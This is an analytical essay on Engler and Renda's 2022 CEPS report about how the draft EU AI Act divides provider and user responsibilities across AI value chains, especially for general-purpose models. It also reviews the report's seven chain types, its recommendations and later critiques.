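# Engler and Renda's 2022 CEPS report on the AI value chain and the EU AI Act

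## The report and the draft law it set out to correct

*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), by Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, is a 30-page policy report on who should be responsible for an AI system when several organisations helped build it. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, published it on 30 September 2022, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Engler and Renda called the proposal "ambitious and welcome" but objected to its "linear view" of how AI reaches the market, in which one company sells a system and is solely accountable for it if it is high-risk. In practice, one firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, which can leave none of them knowing enough to meet the law's requirements alone.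 The report sorts these arrangements into seven types and ends with six recommendations, several of them about general-purpose models.

Engler was then a fellow in governance studies at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Renda was a senior research fellow at CEPS, where he ran the unit on regulation, innovation and the digital economy. He already had a connection to the draft law he was criticising. Under a contract with the Commission, he had led the team behind the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written by staff of CEPS and two consultancies. For the 2022 report, CEPS held two workshops at which experts examined the seven types. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, helped fund the report.

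OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the report appeared, so Engler and Renda were writing about general-purpose models when few people outside the field had used one. Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022), a note published the same day as the report, highlights two of their proposals on such models: a voluntary code of conduct for developers and an exemption for open-source models.

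Engler and Renda use "AI value chain" to mean the organisational process by which an AI system is developed and put into use, as distinct from the technical work of building it. The technical stages include defining the problem, collecting data, training, retraining, testing, integration into software and deployment, though not every system goes through all of them or in that order. The value chain concerns which organisation carries out each stage, and the gaps between stages are natural points for one company to hand work to another. The Commission had also used the term, in stating its objective to place obligations on "all value chain participants", but had not defined it. Engler and Renda therefore had to infer how the Commission understood the chain from the roles it created.

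### Providers, users and high-risk systems

The draft *AI Act* placed nearly all its obligations on two roles. One is the provider, defined as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to place it on the market or put it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so a firm that builds a tool only for its staff is also a provider. A company can also be the provider of a system that somebody else wrote for it. Engler and Renda summarise the provider as the last organisation that develops the system, or integrates it into a product or software, before anyone sells or uses it.

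The draft defines a user as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the employer is the user, and the applicants have no role in the scheme. Engler and Renda point out that the term is easily misunderstood and mention "deployer" as a more accurate word, which the Act as adopted uses. The draft also covers importers and distributors, who mostly have to check that the provider has met its obligations.

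Being a provider did not by itself bring heavy duties. The principle behind the draft, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* sets it out, was to impose regulatory burdens only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. A system could become high-risk in two ways:

- **Through a product.** The system is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product legislation, or is itself such a product, and that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices and machinery are typical fields.
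- **Through its use.** The system is meant for a use listed in Annex III of the draft, which covers eight areas, among them biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

Engler and Renda summarize the product route in a footnote that omits the condition about outside assessment and includes aviation and cars among its examples. Those two fit poorly because the Commission's draft would not have applied to them directly. It left them to their own laws, which were to take the AI requirements into account later. The slip does not weaken the argument, which depends almost entirely on the listed uses.

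Both routes to high-risk status depend on the system's intended purpose. The draft defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider therefore has a good deal of say over whether its system is high-risk. For example, software is high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants.

The draft law required the provider of a high-risk system (a "high-risk provider" for short, or "PHRAIS" in Engler and Renda's abbreviation) to run a risk management process over the system's whole life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Its training, validation and testing data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that, taken literally, few real datasets would meet. The provider also had to write technical documentation before the system went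 on sale, build in automatic logging, supply instructions that users could follow, design the system so that people could oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before marketing or using the system, the provider also had to complete a conformity assessment to verify that it met all these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider did this itself by checking its own quality management and documentation. The exception was remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, for which the Commission foresaw an outside assessor. The provider then had to register systems with a listed use in an EU database. After the sale, the provider had to monitor the system and correct, withdraw or recall it if it did not meet the requirements.

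Users had lighter obligations than providers. They had to follow the provider's instructions, keep any logs they controlled, monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the provider if something went seriously wrong. If they controlled the input data, it had to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, but it did not have to meet the other standards for a provider's training data. Separate transparency rules covered systems of any risk level that converse with people, read emotions or generate deepfakes, but these amounted to telling people what they were dealing with.

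This division makes sense if the provider designs the whole system and the user only feeds it inputs. The provider then has the code, the data and the test results, so it can do the assessment. Engler and Renda complain that the draft directly addressed only this situation.

### How Article 28 moved the duties

The Commission's draft made one exception to this simple picture. Under Article 28, a user, importer, distributor or other third party would become a provider, with all the provider's duties, if it marketed a high-risk system or put one into service under its own name, changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or made a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system.

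If a recruitment agency puts its own brand on a vendor's software for ranking job applicants and resells it, the agency becomes a provider and the vendor remains one. On Engler and Renda's reading, both must then carry out a conformity assessment of the same system. If an employer instead buys the software and uses it to decide which existing staff to dismiss, or retrains it in a way that affects its accuracy, the employer becomes the provider, but the vendor "shall no longer be considered a provider" under the second paragraph of Article 28.

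The rule in Article 28 is understandable, because a company that assessed its product for one purpose can hardly vouch for what a customer later does to it. But the wording was careless. Taken literally, it would have stripped the vendor of its status entirely because one customer had altered one copy. Engler and Renda assume that the Commission meant only the altered system, and note that the text does not say so. Even on that sensible reading, the vendor would escape later surveillance by regulators for the altered system, though it would normally have already done its conformity assessment in order to sell the software. The organisation that knows most about how the software was made would no longer be answerable for that system, and nothing in Article 28 obliged it to give its documentation to the employer that took over its responsibilities.

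The Commission's draft defined a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system, made after it went on the market or into service, that either affected its compliance with the high-risk requirements or altered the intended purpose for which it had been assessed. Any such change required a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, however, changes did not count as substantial if the provider had planned for them in its original assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

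Engler and Renda write that the draft leaves the original provider to determine, in its own conformity assessment, what types of change would be substantial. That goes further than the text. The draft's exception covers only systems that continue to learn, and it lets the provider list changes that are *not* substantial rather than control the whole definition. But they have a point about learning systems, since the company drawing up the list has an interest in where responsibility ends up. The Act as adopted keeps the basic mechanism, and someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may still become its new provider, as *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, describes.

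Article 28 also had a gap. Its clauses on changed purpose and substantial modification applied only to systems that were already high-risk. On a strict reading, neither clause covered someone who took a harmless system already on the market and gave it a high-risk purpose. Engler and Renda call this a small loophole in a footnote and doubt that the Commission intended it. They are probably right about the intention, but the loophole is larger when the harmless system is a general-purpose model.

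### Why developers of general-purpose models fell outside

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different kinds of task, and other companies can build it into many different systems. Engler and Renda count a language model that can both complete sentences and summarise documents as general-purpose, but not a facial recognition model used by both the police and a shop, because that model does the same face matching in both places. In 2022 developers mostly supplied GPAI models to other companies in one of two ways. They could hand over the model object, which is the trained model as a file that the recipient can run, test and alter, or they could offer API access, which lets a customer send inputs to the model over the internet and get outputs back without holding the model.

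The Commission's draft neither mentioned general-purpose models nor exempted them, but Engler and Renda show that the developers of these models would still have escaped nearly every duty. Under the draft, a company that developed a general-purpose model and put it on the market was a provider, but the heavy duties fell only on providers of high-risk systems. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose. A model offered for no particular purpose was therefore not a high-risk system, and its developer had no high-risk duties.

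Suppose a customer uses the model to rank job applicants. A customer that has bought the model object will usually fine-tune it, training it further on data for the narrower task. Engler and Renda say that this would probably count as a substantial modification under Article 28 and so make the customer the high-risk provider. Read strictly, though, Article 28 has a loophole, which they describe themselves, and does not cover this case because the model was not high-risk when the customer got it. Even without Article 28, a customer that develops a hiring tool and puts it into service under its own name fits the ordinary definition of a provider. The same is true of a customer with API access, but its position is harder because it must answer for the accuracy and robustness of a system whose main component it cannot open.

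So model developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" have been exempt in effect. But a developer that marketed its own model for hiring would have been a high-risk provider, and one that ran a public chatbot would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. If the draft had been in force when ChatGPT appeared, the disclosure rule would have applied to it, but the high-risk requirements would not, because it was a chatbot with no listed high-risk purpose.

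The Commission had noticed that companies were building on each other's models. Recital 60, in the draft's explanatory preamble, mentions the "complexity of the artificial intelligence value chain" and calls on suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" to cooperate with providers and users. Engler and Renda cite this recital but paraphrase it as being about the supply of "AI systems", which omits the pre-trained models. Providers of high-risk systems would also have had to explain in their technical documentation how they had used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties.

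These passages weaken the charge that the Commission saw the value chain only as a straight line, but they strengthen the practical complaint. The company building the hiring tool had a binding duty to document the model inside it, while the company that made the model was only asked to cooperate "as appropriate", in a recital that creates no obligation of its own. Engler and Renda also worried that developers would have a reason to sell models in whatever form kept them clear of the rules and leave the obligations to their customers. The Council and the European Parliament were already working on amendments by then.

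## Seven ways of dividing the work, and who becomes responsible

Engler and Renda sorted AI value chains into seven types to see how the draft AI Act would work beyond the simple case of one provider and one user: one type with a single organisation, five with two, and one with more than two. For each type, they worked out who would be the high-risk provider. They illustrated the types with different products, from warehouse software to exam monitoring, some of which, such as a voice assistant, would probably not have been high-risk. The table below uses the same product throughout to make the types easier to compare. The product is a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use however the employer obtains it.

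| Type | How the ranking tool comes about | Who holds the code, data and model | High-risk provider under the 2021 draft | Can that party do what the law asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-house development | The employer's own engineers build it | Employer holds all three | Employer | Yes |
| 2. Contracting | A contractor builds it to order | Employer holds what the contract hands over; contractor knows how it works | Employer | Only with the contractor's help |
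| 3. Restricted access | A vendor trains it and sells access through an application or API | Vendor holds all three; employer only submits applications | Vendor | Yes |
| 4. Software with AI code | A vendor sells untrained software; the employer trains it on its own hiring records | Vendor controls the code; employer has the data; the model sits inside software the employer cannot open | Probably the vendor, possibly the employer | No, neither can alone |
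| 5. Learning system | A vendor sells a trained tool that keeps learning from the employer's decisions | Vendor has the code and original data; employer supplies new data that changes the model | Vendor, unless the employer's data changes the tool substantially | Yes at the time of sale, less so later |
| 6. Fine-tuning | An HR software firm buys a trained model and trains it further on hiring data | First developer has the original data; HR firm has the model object and the new data | HR firm; also the first developer, for its own version, if that was already high-risk | Largely, but it cannot inspect the original data |
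| 7. Integration | An HR software firm combines several suppliers' systems | Each supplier has its own code and data; HR firm controls the combination | HR firm; also any supplier whose component was already high-risk, for that component | Depends on its access to the components |

In all of these cases, an applicant the tool ranks 180th out of 200 gets no interview. But the company that must show that the ranking is accurate and the data is sound may be the employer, a vendor the applicant has never heard of, or an HR software firm between the two.

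The draft Act handled in-house development and restricted access well, because in both cases the provider has everything it needs for the assessment. This no longer holds for restricted access when the vendor sells a general-purpose model.

### Unclear responsibility in contracting and fine-tuning

Engler and Renda say the high-risk provider is hardest to identify in the contracting and fine-tuning types. Their analysis of contracting is less uncertain than that suggests. A contractor who builds a ranking tool to order neither uses nor markets it, so the employer is the provider. Some cases are less clear. For example, a contractor who delivers nearly the same tool to a dozen employers looks much like a software vendor, and the draft Act drew no clear line between the two.

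The bigger problem with contracting is that the employer must vouch for a tool it controls but did not build and may not understand. Engler and Renda also see an incentive for developers to sell their work as a service, because a firm that builds a ranking tool on commission leaves the provider's duties to the client, but would have all of them if it marketed the same tool itself.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct of this general kind, which keeps to the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, "avoision". They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a motive, but they concede that there is little documentation so far of companies doing this in response to the AI Act. The incentive is probably also weaker than it looks, because the cost passes to the employer. An employer that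 knows it will be the provider can ask for a lower price or insist that the contractor help with the assessment, so the arrangement mainly hurts employers that do not know.

When one company fine-tunes another's model, responsibility depends on what the first developer sold. If it sold a general language model and an HR software firm trains it further on hiring records, Engler and Renda treat the HR firm as the only high-risk provider. If the original was already a tool for ranking nurses and the HR firm adapts it to rank lawyers, the first developer had to assess its own version. The HR firm must assess the new version only if its changes amount to a substantial modification.

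Engler and Renda find it reasonable to make the second developer responsible, because it holds the model object and can test and alter it. That is a good reason as far as testing goes, but the draft also set standards for training data, which does not come with a model object. The HR firm can answer for its own hiring records, but for the rest of the data it has to trust the first developer or ask for that company's assessment as part of the purchase. Even with better paperwork, nobody can cleanly separate a fine-tuned system into its original parts to see whose work caused which behaviour, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. If the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, the cause could be the original training text, the hiring records or both.

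Integration raises similar questions but involves more companies. A firm that combines a CV reader, a video analyser and a scoring model into one ranking tool is the high-risk provider of that tool. Suppliers of components that were already high-risk must assess those components, but Article 28 relieves them of responsibility for the combined tool. This is sensible in principle because components that work well alone can fail together. In practice, the integrator is much better placed if it has bought the models themselves and not just access to them.

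### Code with one company, data with another

Software with AI code is the least familiar type and fits the draft Act worst. The vendor sells software that has a specific purpose and includes code for training a model, but supplies neither data nor a trained model. The software automatically trains the model on records the buyer enters. Engler and Renda give the example of American software for setting college tuition prices, whose vendor never sees individual colleges' data. They exclude statistics packages such as Stata, which people can use for any analysis.

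Suppose an employer buys untrained software for ranking job applicants and trains it on ten years of hiring records. The vendor is probably the provider, because it sold a product meant for ranking applicants. But one could argue that the vendor has not sold an AI system, since untrained software cannot yet produce the outputs that the draft Act's definition requires. And if training the software counts as a substantial modification, the employer replaces the vendor as the provider of the high-risk system.

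Neither company is in a good position to do the assessment. If the employer's managers used to favour men, the tool may learn to do the same. The vendor does not have the records that would show this, and the employer cannot see how the code handles them. The employer can still run test applications through the tool and compare the results for men and women, but it cannot document the training method or repair it. So Engler and Renda's warning that compliance "may be functionally impossible" for either company is more convincing for documentation and repair than for testing.

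*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) provides some later evidence on how buyers cope. It tested eight AutoML tools, which automate the choice and tuning of models, on HR datasets. The tools relied heavily on users to notice and correct bias, and few of them showed warnings or compared results between demographic groups. They are similar to the software in Engler and Renda's type, but closer to general statistics software, and four of the eight are code libraries rather than packaged products. Still, an HR manager with plenty of data and no training in data science would face much the same difficulty with either kind.

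The vendor also has some influence over who is responsible, most clearly for systems that keep learning in use, such as a ranking tool that adjusts itself each time the employer invites or rejects someone. After a year, the tool may behave quite differently from the one the vendor assessed. Whether the employer then becomes the provider would largely depend on which changes the vendor had listed in advance. The same rule arguably applies when a buyer trains software that was sold untrained. Engler and Renda expect vendors to use this leeway in two opposite ways. A vendor of software with AI code would want to remain the only high-risk provider, since customers might not buy a product that required them to do a conformity assessment. A vendor of a learning system might instead use the leeway to reduce its own exposure. Both are plausible, and much would depend on whether the customers are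 small shops or banks with legal departments.

The leeway has grown since, because the adopted definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in its first assessment. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, that is likely to be a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether retraining the tool on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, would count as one. It is also unclear whether it would count if the vendor replaced the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. CERRE therefore calls the scope of the first assessment a "strategic choice" for the provider. But planned changes must stay within the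 limits set in the risk assessment, so a vendor that wants to cover all its customers' retraining has to examine the risks of that retraining beforehand.

Engler and Renda's third recommendation is to discourage, but not ban, software with AI code for high-risk uses. They want the Act to state that this business model, or any other in which no single organisation can evaluate the whole system, is more likely to lead to non-compliance. Vendors might then give buyers far more control over the software, or switch to building tools on contract. Two European Parliament committees had proposed a milder change, letting the vendor pass the data governance duties to the buyer by contract. Engler and Renda thought this insufficient because each company would still lack half of what it needed to judge the tool's accuracy and robustness.

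Engler and Renda's diagnosis is better than their remedy. Contracting is one of the two types they single out for unclear responsibility, and it can leave a client answering for a tool it does not understand. It is also likely to cost more, and they note that smaller businesses use off-the-shelf software more often. Stating that a business model tends to break the rules does not oblige anyone to act. Requiring the vendor and buyer to assess the trained tool together would address the split between them more directly. Engler and Renda come close to this when they write that meaningful compliance may require both companies to cooperate, but their recommendation does not include it.

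### What contracts and guidance can settle

Since the draft left so much open, Engler and Renda expect contracts to be important. An employer can require its contractor to help with the conformity assessment, and a firm that fine-tunes or integrates other companies' systems can ask those companies for their earlier assessments. They also suggest that a high-risk provider could transfer legal obligations by contract to a company that collected its data. This is imprecise, because a contract may allow the provider to sue its supplier, but the regulator will still hold the provider responsible. Contracts are also of limited use to a small firm whose supplier offers only standard terms.

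Engler and Renda's fifth recommendation is that the Act reduce the guesswork by explicitly discussing common arrangements, such as contracting and fine-tuning, and specifying who would normally be the high-risk provider in each. The AI Board, an advisory body proposed in the draft, could then issue guidance as new arrangements appeared. This would particularly help companies that do not realise they are providers.

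Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) give a reason to prefer the guidance to the explicit list. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, they argue that legislators should set general principles for cooperation rather than fully prescribe roles, because fixed roles quickly become outdated. Making clear which company is responsible also does not give that company access to the code or data it lacks, so the fifth recommendation could not have solved the problem of software with AI code.

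### Chains that the seven types miss

Engler and Renda call their typology "likely incomplete" and give no figures on how common each type is. This omission matters especially for software with AI code. Wang and colleagues write that AI for specific tasks typically comes from a tightly integrated chain, in which developer and customer often work together. If that is right, vendors who never see the data are rarer than the typology suggests.

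The typology also leaves out companies that collect and prepare data, on the grounds that the draft put no duties directly on them. This is an odd reason, because contractors had no provider duties either, yet they get their own type. A company that sells biased hiring records can do as much damage to a ranking tool as one that writes bad code. The legal position has not changed much. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that supplying data annotation, model testing or cloud services does not automatically make a company a provider.

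Engler and Renda mention one hybrid. OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune its models through an API, which they place between restricted access and fine-tuning. The arrangement is closer to software with AI code, however, in how it divides access and knowledge between the companies. An HR firm that fine-tunes a model this way knows its own hiring records but cannot inspect the model, while the model's developer, which can inspect it, may know little about how the firm will use it. The reason for trusting a second developer with the assessment is that it holds the model object, which the HR firm does not. The third recommendation would arguably cover this case, since it extends to any analogous situation in which no one can evaluate the whole system.

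Chains have become longer since 2022. Schnurr (2026) sets out three scenarios in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a second CERRE paper. In the simplest, a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose system such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. Under the seven types, this could count as two instances of restricted access. But the types capture little of the extra layer's effect, which is that the company at the end may have no dealings with the model's developer and so no contract under which to ask for information.

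Schnurr's second scenario adds a cloud company that hosts other developers' models and rents out access to them. This is now a common way to obtain a model, and Meyers and colleagues report that Microsoft's catalogue alone had more than 1,700 models. An HR firm that builds its ranking tool on such a platform has a contract with the host, but perhaps none with the model's developer. The host need not have written the code, trained the model or used the tool, so it fits none of the seven types. Meyers and colleagues also find its legal position unclear, because it does not fit neatly as a distributor, a provider or a supplier.

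The same scenario includes retrieval, in which a system looks up outside documents while producing an answer. A ranking tool might consult the employer's current job descriptions. As with a learning system, the rankings can change after the assessment, but the model itself stays the same. In a footnote, Engler and Renda point out a related gap: the draft did not distinguish between input data that changes how a system behaves and data that it merely processes, a distinction that retrieved documents blur. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and heavier fine-tuning as substantial. That rule would be easy to apply, though a new set of documents could alter a ranking more than minor fine-tuning does.

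Schnurr's third scenario concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. Integration covers part of this scenario, since an HR firm that assembles a screening agent from several specialised agents, each with its own model, is still an integrator that has chosen its components. But the agent may also call a search engine or another web service while it is running, and none of the seven types includes a supplier that joins the chain only then. The HR firm would find it hard to get a written agreement from every such service, and the services' operators may not know that they are contributing to a hiring decision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which leaves their responsibilities mostly to contracts.

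Newer typologies classify companies rather than the arrangements between them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which can be linked in a chain of any length. However, a list of roles does not show who can see the code and who can see the data, which was the most useful thing Engler and Renda's approach showed.

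Some chains have no integrator. CERRE describes a hospital that connects four separately assessed systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff about a patient on the ward. A routine update that improves the first system's estimates may make the second work less well, even though nobody has changed the second system. The same could happen to an employer whose CV screener passes its scores to a separate interview tool. Each vendor has done its assessment, and there may be no single change that counts as substantial.

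The seven types also depend on somebody deciding what a system is for. CERRE considers a general assistant that a company gives to all its staff and that later gains the ability to plan and use tools. In the HR department, it might begin comparing candidates without anyone having set it up to do so. It would then function as a ranking tool, although no vendor would have sold it for hiring and no employer would have chosen it for that purpose.

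## How the report would divide duties for general-purpose models

When Engler and Renda wrote their report, EU lawmakers had produced three quite different texts and were still arguing about what duties the developer of a general-purpose model should have to the companies that use it for a specific purpose.

### The drafts on the table in 2022

Two of the texts came from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate and the country holding the six-month presidency drafts the compromises. Slovenia drafted the first, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November 2021. Its new Article 52a stated explicitly that offering a general-purpose system does not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The accompanying recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces, applied this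 to open-source and other systems alike. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would be the provider. Engler and Renda read the text as clarifying what the Commission had meant all along, but it went slightly further by closing the loophole in Article 28 for repurposed systems.

France, which held the next presidency, proposed nearly the opposite on 13 May 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) would make any general-purpose system that *might* serve a high-risk purpose, alone or inside another system, meet the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The main requirements it left out were logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product. The developer would assess its own conformity, register the system, and "cooperate with and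 provide the necessary information to" companies building high-risk systems on it. These duties would apply regardless of whether the system was open source or a customer would fine-tune it. Since almost any general-purpose model could end up in some high-risk product, Engler and Renda conclude that the rules would in effect cover all of them.

Small and medium-sized companies, meaning those with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover under €50 million, were exempt. So was any developer that had explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Such a developer still had to act if it learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse. Engler and Renda point out that a company with an API can cut off offending customers, whereas one that has released its model as open source cannot.

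The third text came from Benifei and Tudorache (2022), who led the European Parliament's work on the Act for its internal market and civil liberties committees. In their *Draft Report* of 20 April, they opposed exempting any type of system in advance, "including general purpose AI". They would let a provider share its obligations with users by agreement if it could not meet them for objective reasons, but they otherwise left the Commission's approach to general-purpose models unchanged. Open Future's *imco libe draft report* records no amendments on the subject. Engler and Renda did find a recital under which systems with "indeterminate uses" should receive particular attention, a phrase that almost certainly refers to general-purpose models.

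### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Engler and Renda take their principle for dividing duties from accident law. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Engler and Renda define this as whoever can most effectively identify a risk and act to reduce it. They split this into the questions of where in the value chain risks are easiest to detect and who is best placed to address them.

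For general-purpose models, the answers can be different companies. The developer knows how the model works but not what customers will use it for, and it may have no control over the finished product. A firm that builds a ranking tool on the model knows the use and can monitor the results, but it lacks inside knowledge of the model. So neither can avoid the whole risk at the lowest cost. Engler and Renda conclude that the two must share information, and that duties should depend on factors such as who knows the model best and who chooses the data. Ideally, they write, the provider of a high-risk system that relies on someone else's model would be entitled to enough information to assess the system and monitor it after sale. They leave open whether the market will supply this information or regulators must intervene, either with guidance on contracts, as in Japan, or with binding requirements.

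This framing is sensible but less conclusive than it seems. Engler and Renda say that a full analysis is beyond their scope, and they don't estimate anyone's costs. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. An HR firm can discover this cheaply by running test applications. But if the cause lies in the original training, the developer could fix it once for every customer, while each HR firm would have to find its own workaround. The case for upstream duties therefore grows with the number of customers a model has, and Engler and Renda give this little weight. Teichmann uses four criteria (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability) and assigns safety duties as well as transparency duties to those who train models, leaving risk management and oversight in a particular setting to those downstream.

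### The recommendations and their reasons

Recommendation 1 is that the Act should discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk uses. A customer with API access cannot prune the model or retrain it to withstand attacks, and because APIs charge by the amount of data, every round of testing costs money. Engler and Renda think that meeting the Act's requirements this way would be very difficult and at times "functionally impossible", even with the duties in the French draft. They would have the Act warn companies that building a high-risk system on an API leaves them seriously exposed, rather than ban the practice. Their list of methods that are hard to use through an API also includes red teaming, but that mostly means trying inputs that might make a model misbehave, which anyone with API access can do.

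Recommendation 2, which calls for "soft commitments" from developers, responds to the French draft. Engler and Renda argue that even a responsible and well-funded developer cannot foresee all the uses of its model, so a conformity assessment for each foreseeable use would be too burdensome and perhaps impossible. They also worry that an assessed model would give false comfort, and want the Act to make clear that building on one does not guarantee compliance. In place of these assessments, they propose a voluntary code of conduct under which developers would commit to the principles of trustworthy AI and explain how customers can follow them, in proportion to what the developers can know when they release the model.

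Both recommendations include options for binding duties, which their wording makes easy to miss and which Open Future's note on the report left out. The first includes an option to require developers to collaborate actively with downstream companies, for the initial assessment and for as long as the product is on the market. The second includes, alongside the voluntary code, an option to require developers to state which uses they had in mind during design and training, or even which uses they think the Act should allow. Engler and Renda present these duties only as possibilities, so it is hard to tell how much compulsion they wanted. The French draft already had a duty to collaborate, which their account of that draft does not mention, although they were clearer than the draft that the duty should continue after sale.

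Recommendation 4 would exempt the release of open-source models from the Act, as long as the whole model object can be downloaded under an open-source licence. The only high-risk provider would be whoever used the model for a high-risk purpose. Engler and Renda argue that outsiders can examine and improve an open model, and that regulating its release would hold back research. They also argue that people affected by high-risk systems would lose no protection, because the Act would still cover the use. They thought the French exemptions were unclear enough to deter researchers. But they have doubts about models that need massive hardware to run, which are open only in a limited sense, and suggest that smaller firms might rely on third-party audits of large open-source systems.

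In recommendation 6, Engler and Renda endorse the new duties for users in the Parliament's draft report. An employer using a tool to rank job applicants would have to tell them about it and have competent, properly trained staff oversee it. This recommendation is the easiest to justify by the cheapest-cost-avoider test, because the employer deals with the applicants and the model's developer does not know who they are.

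### Engler's stronger proposal

Six weeks after the report, Engler went further in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022). He argued that a developer that wants to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education or any other high-risk use "should have to transfer the AI model object", together with documentation about the data and training. The downstream company would then have everything it needed to bear full responsibility. The rule would apply to all pre-trained models, so the EU would not need to define general-purpose AI.

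The report had rejected a ban on API access for high-risk uses, and a duty to transfer the model would have nearly the same effect. The article also drops the idea that the developer should keep helping after the sale. Engler expects developers to resist, since an API earns continuous fees and protects their intellectual property, but he argues that too much is at stake in these areas to defer to them. However, a developer could stop selling to customers in these areas. European hospitals and employers might then have to use whatever models they could get as files, which would not necessarily be the safest.

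Engler also acknowledges that the proposal, which deals with risks from commercial use, "does nothing" about what the article calls proliferation harms, such as fake pornography, harassment and disinformation that people make with freely available models. It "probably makes them mildly worse" by putting more copies into circulation. Engler thinks no rule about the models themselves can prevent these harms and would leave them to content moderation and laws on online platforms. That claim is too strong, at least for models behind an API, because their developers can watch for misuse and cut people off. Whether the harms would be only mildly worse also depends on what a leaked model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)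 as a serious risk, and consider that someone with privileged access might use a model for a cyberattack.

### What the critics wanted instead

On 25 October 2022, ten civil society organisations sent members of the European Parliament a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). It asked for almost the opposite of recommendation 2, with developers of general-purpose systems having to meet all the high-risk requirements regardless of how they released their systems. The signatories included Access Now, European Digital Rights and the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund Engler and Renda's report. The institute's signature at least suggests that its funding did not ensure that the report agreed with it.

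The signatories argued that a handful of rich companies develop these systems, that a single system can underlie several hundred applications, and that any fault in it carries over to all of them. Downstream companies do not know why the developer designed the model as it did and usually cannot change it. Even with control over the model, they would probably lack the capacity to make sense of so much data. Engler's article two weeks later proposed giving them the model, which would address the lack of control but not the lack of capacity. The signatories did not explain how a developer could assess risks in uses it did not know about. They left testing for such uses, along with human oversight, to the downstream companies.

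Later research on hiring supports both sides. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had commercial and open models evaluate job applicants. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups, and instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. They reduced the bias by finding the directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them. An HR firm can do that only if it has access to the model's internals, as Engler wanted. It also needs someone with the right expertise, and few HR firms employ such people.

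*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when reading Japanese CVs, even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender. The study traces the bias to the applicant's name. If that is right, an employer could at least remove names before giving the applications to the model. This requires little skill and no access to the model, although other details in a CV can also reveal a person's gender.

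Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, took a middle position in its November 2022 brief *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its example is a company that uses a language model to summarise applicants' writing samples. The company accesses the model through an API and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. The company cannot document the original training data, which may be a trade secret, and the developer cannot test the summaries properly because it does not know about this use and has never seen the samples. Mozilla would have the developer undergo a conformity assessment for everything it can control and give the company the information it needs. The company would arrange human oversight and test the system in conditions close to real use.

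This follows from the cheapest-cost-avoider test at least as well as Engler and Renda's own recommendations do, because it divides the duties by who can carry them out and makes both sets of duties binding. Mozilla also improves on recommendation 4 by exempting open-source models only if they are not a commercial service and downstream companies can get the information they need to comply. Under Engler and Renda's version, a developer could publish a model file without describing the training data and have no obligations to anyone.

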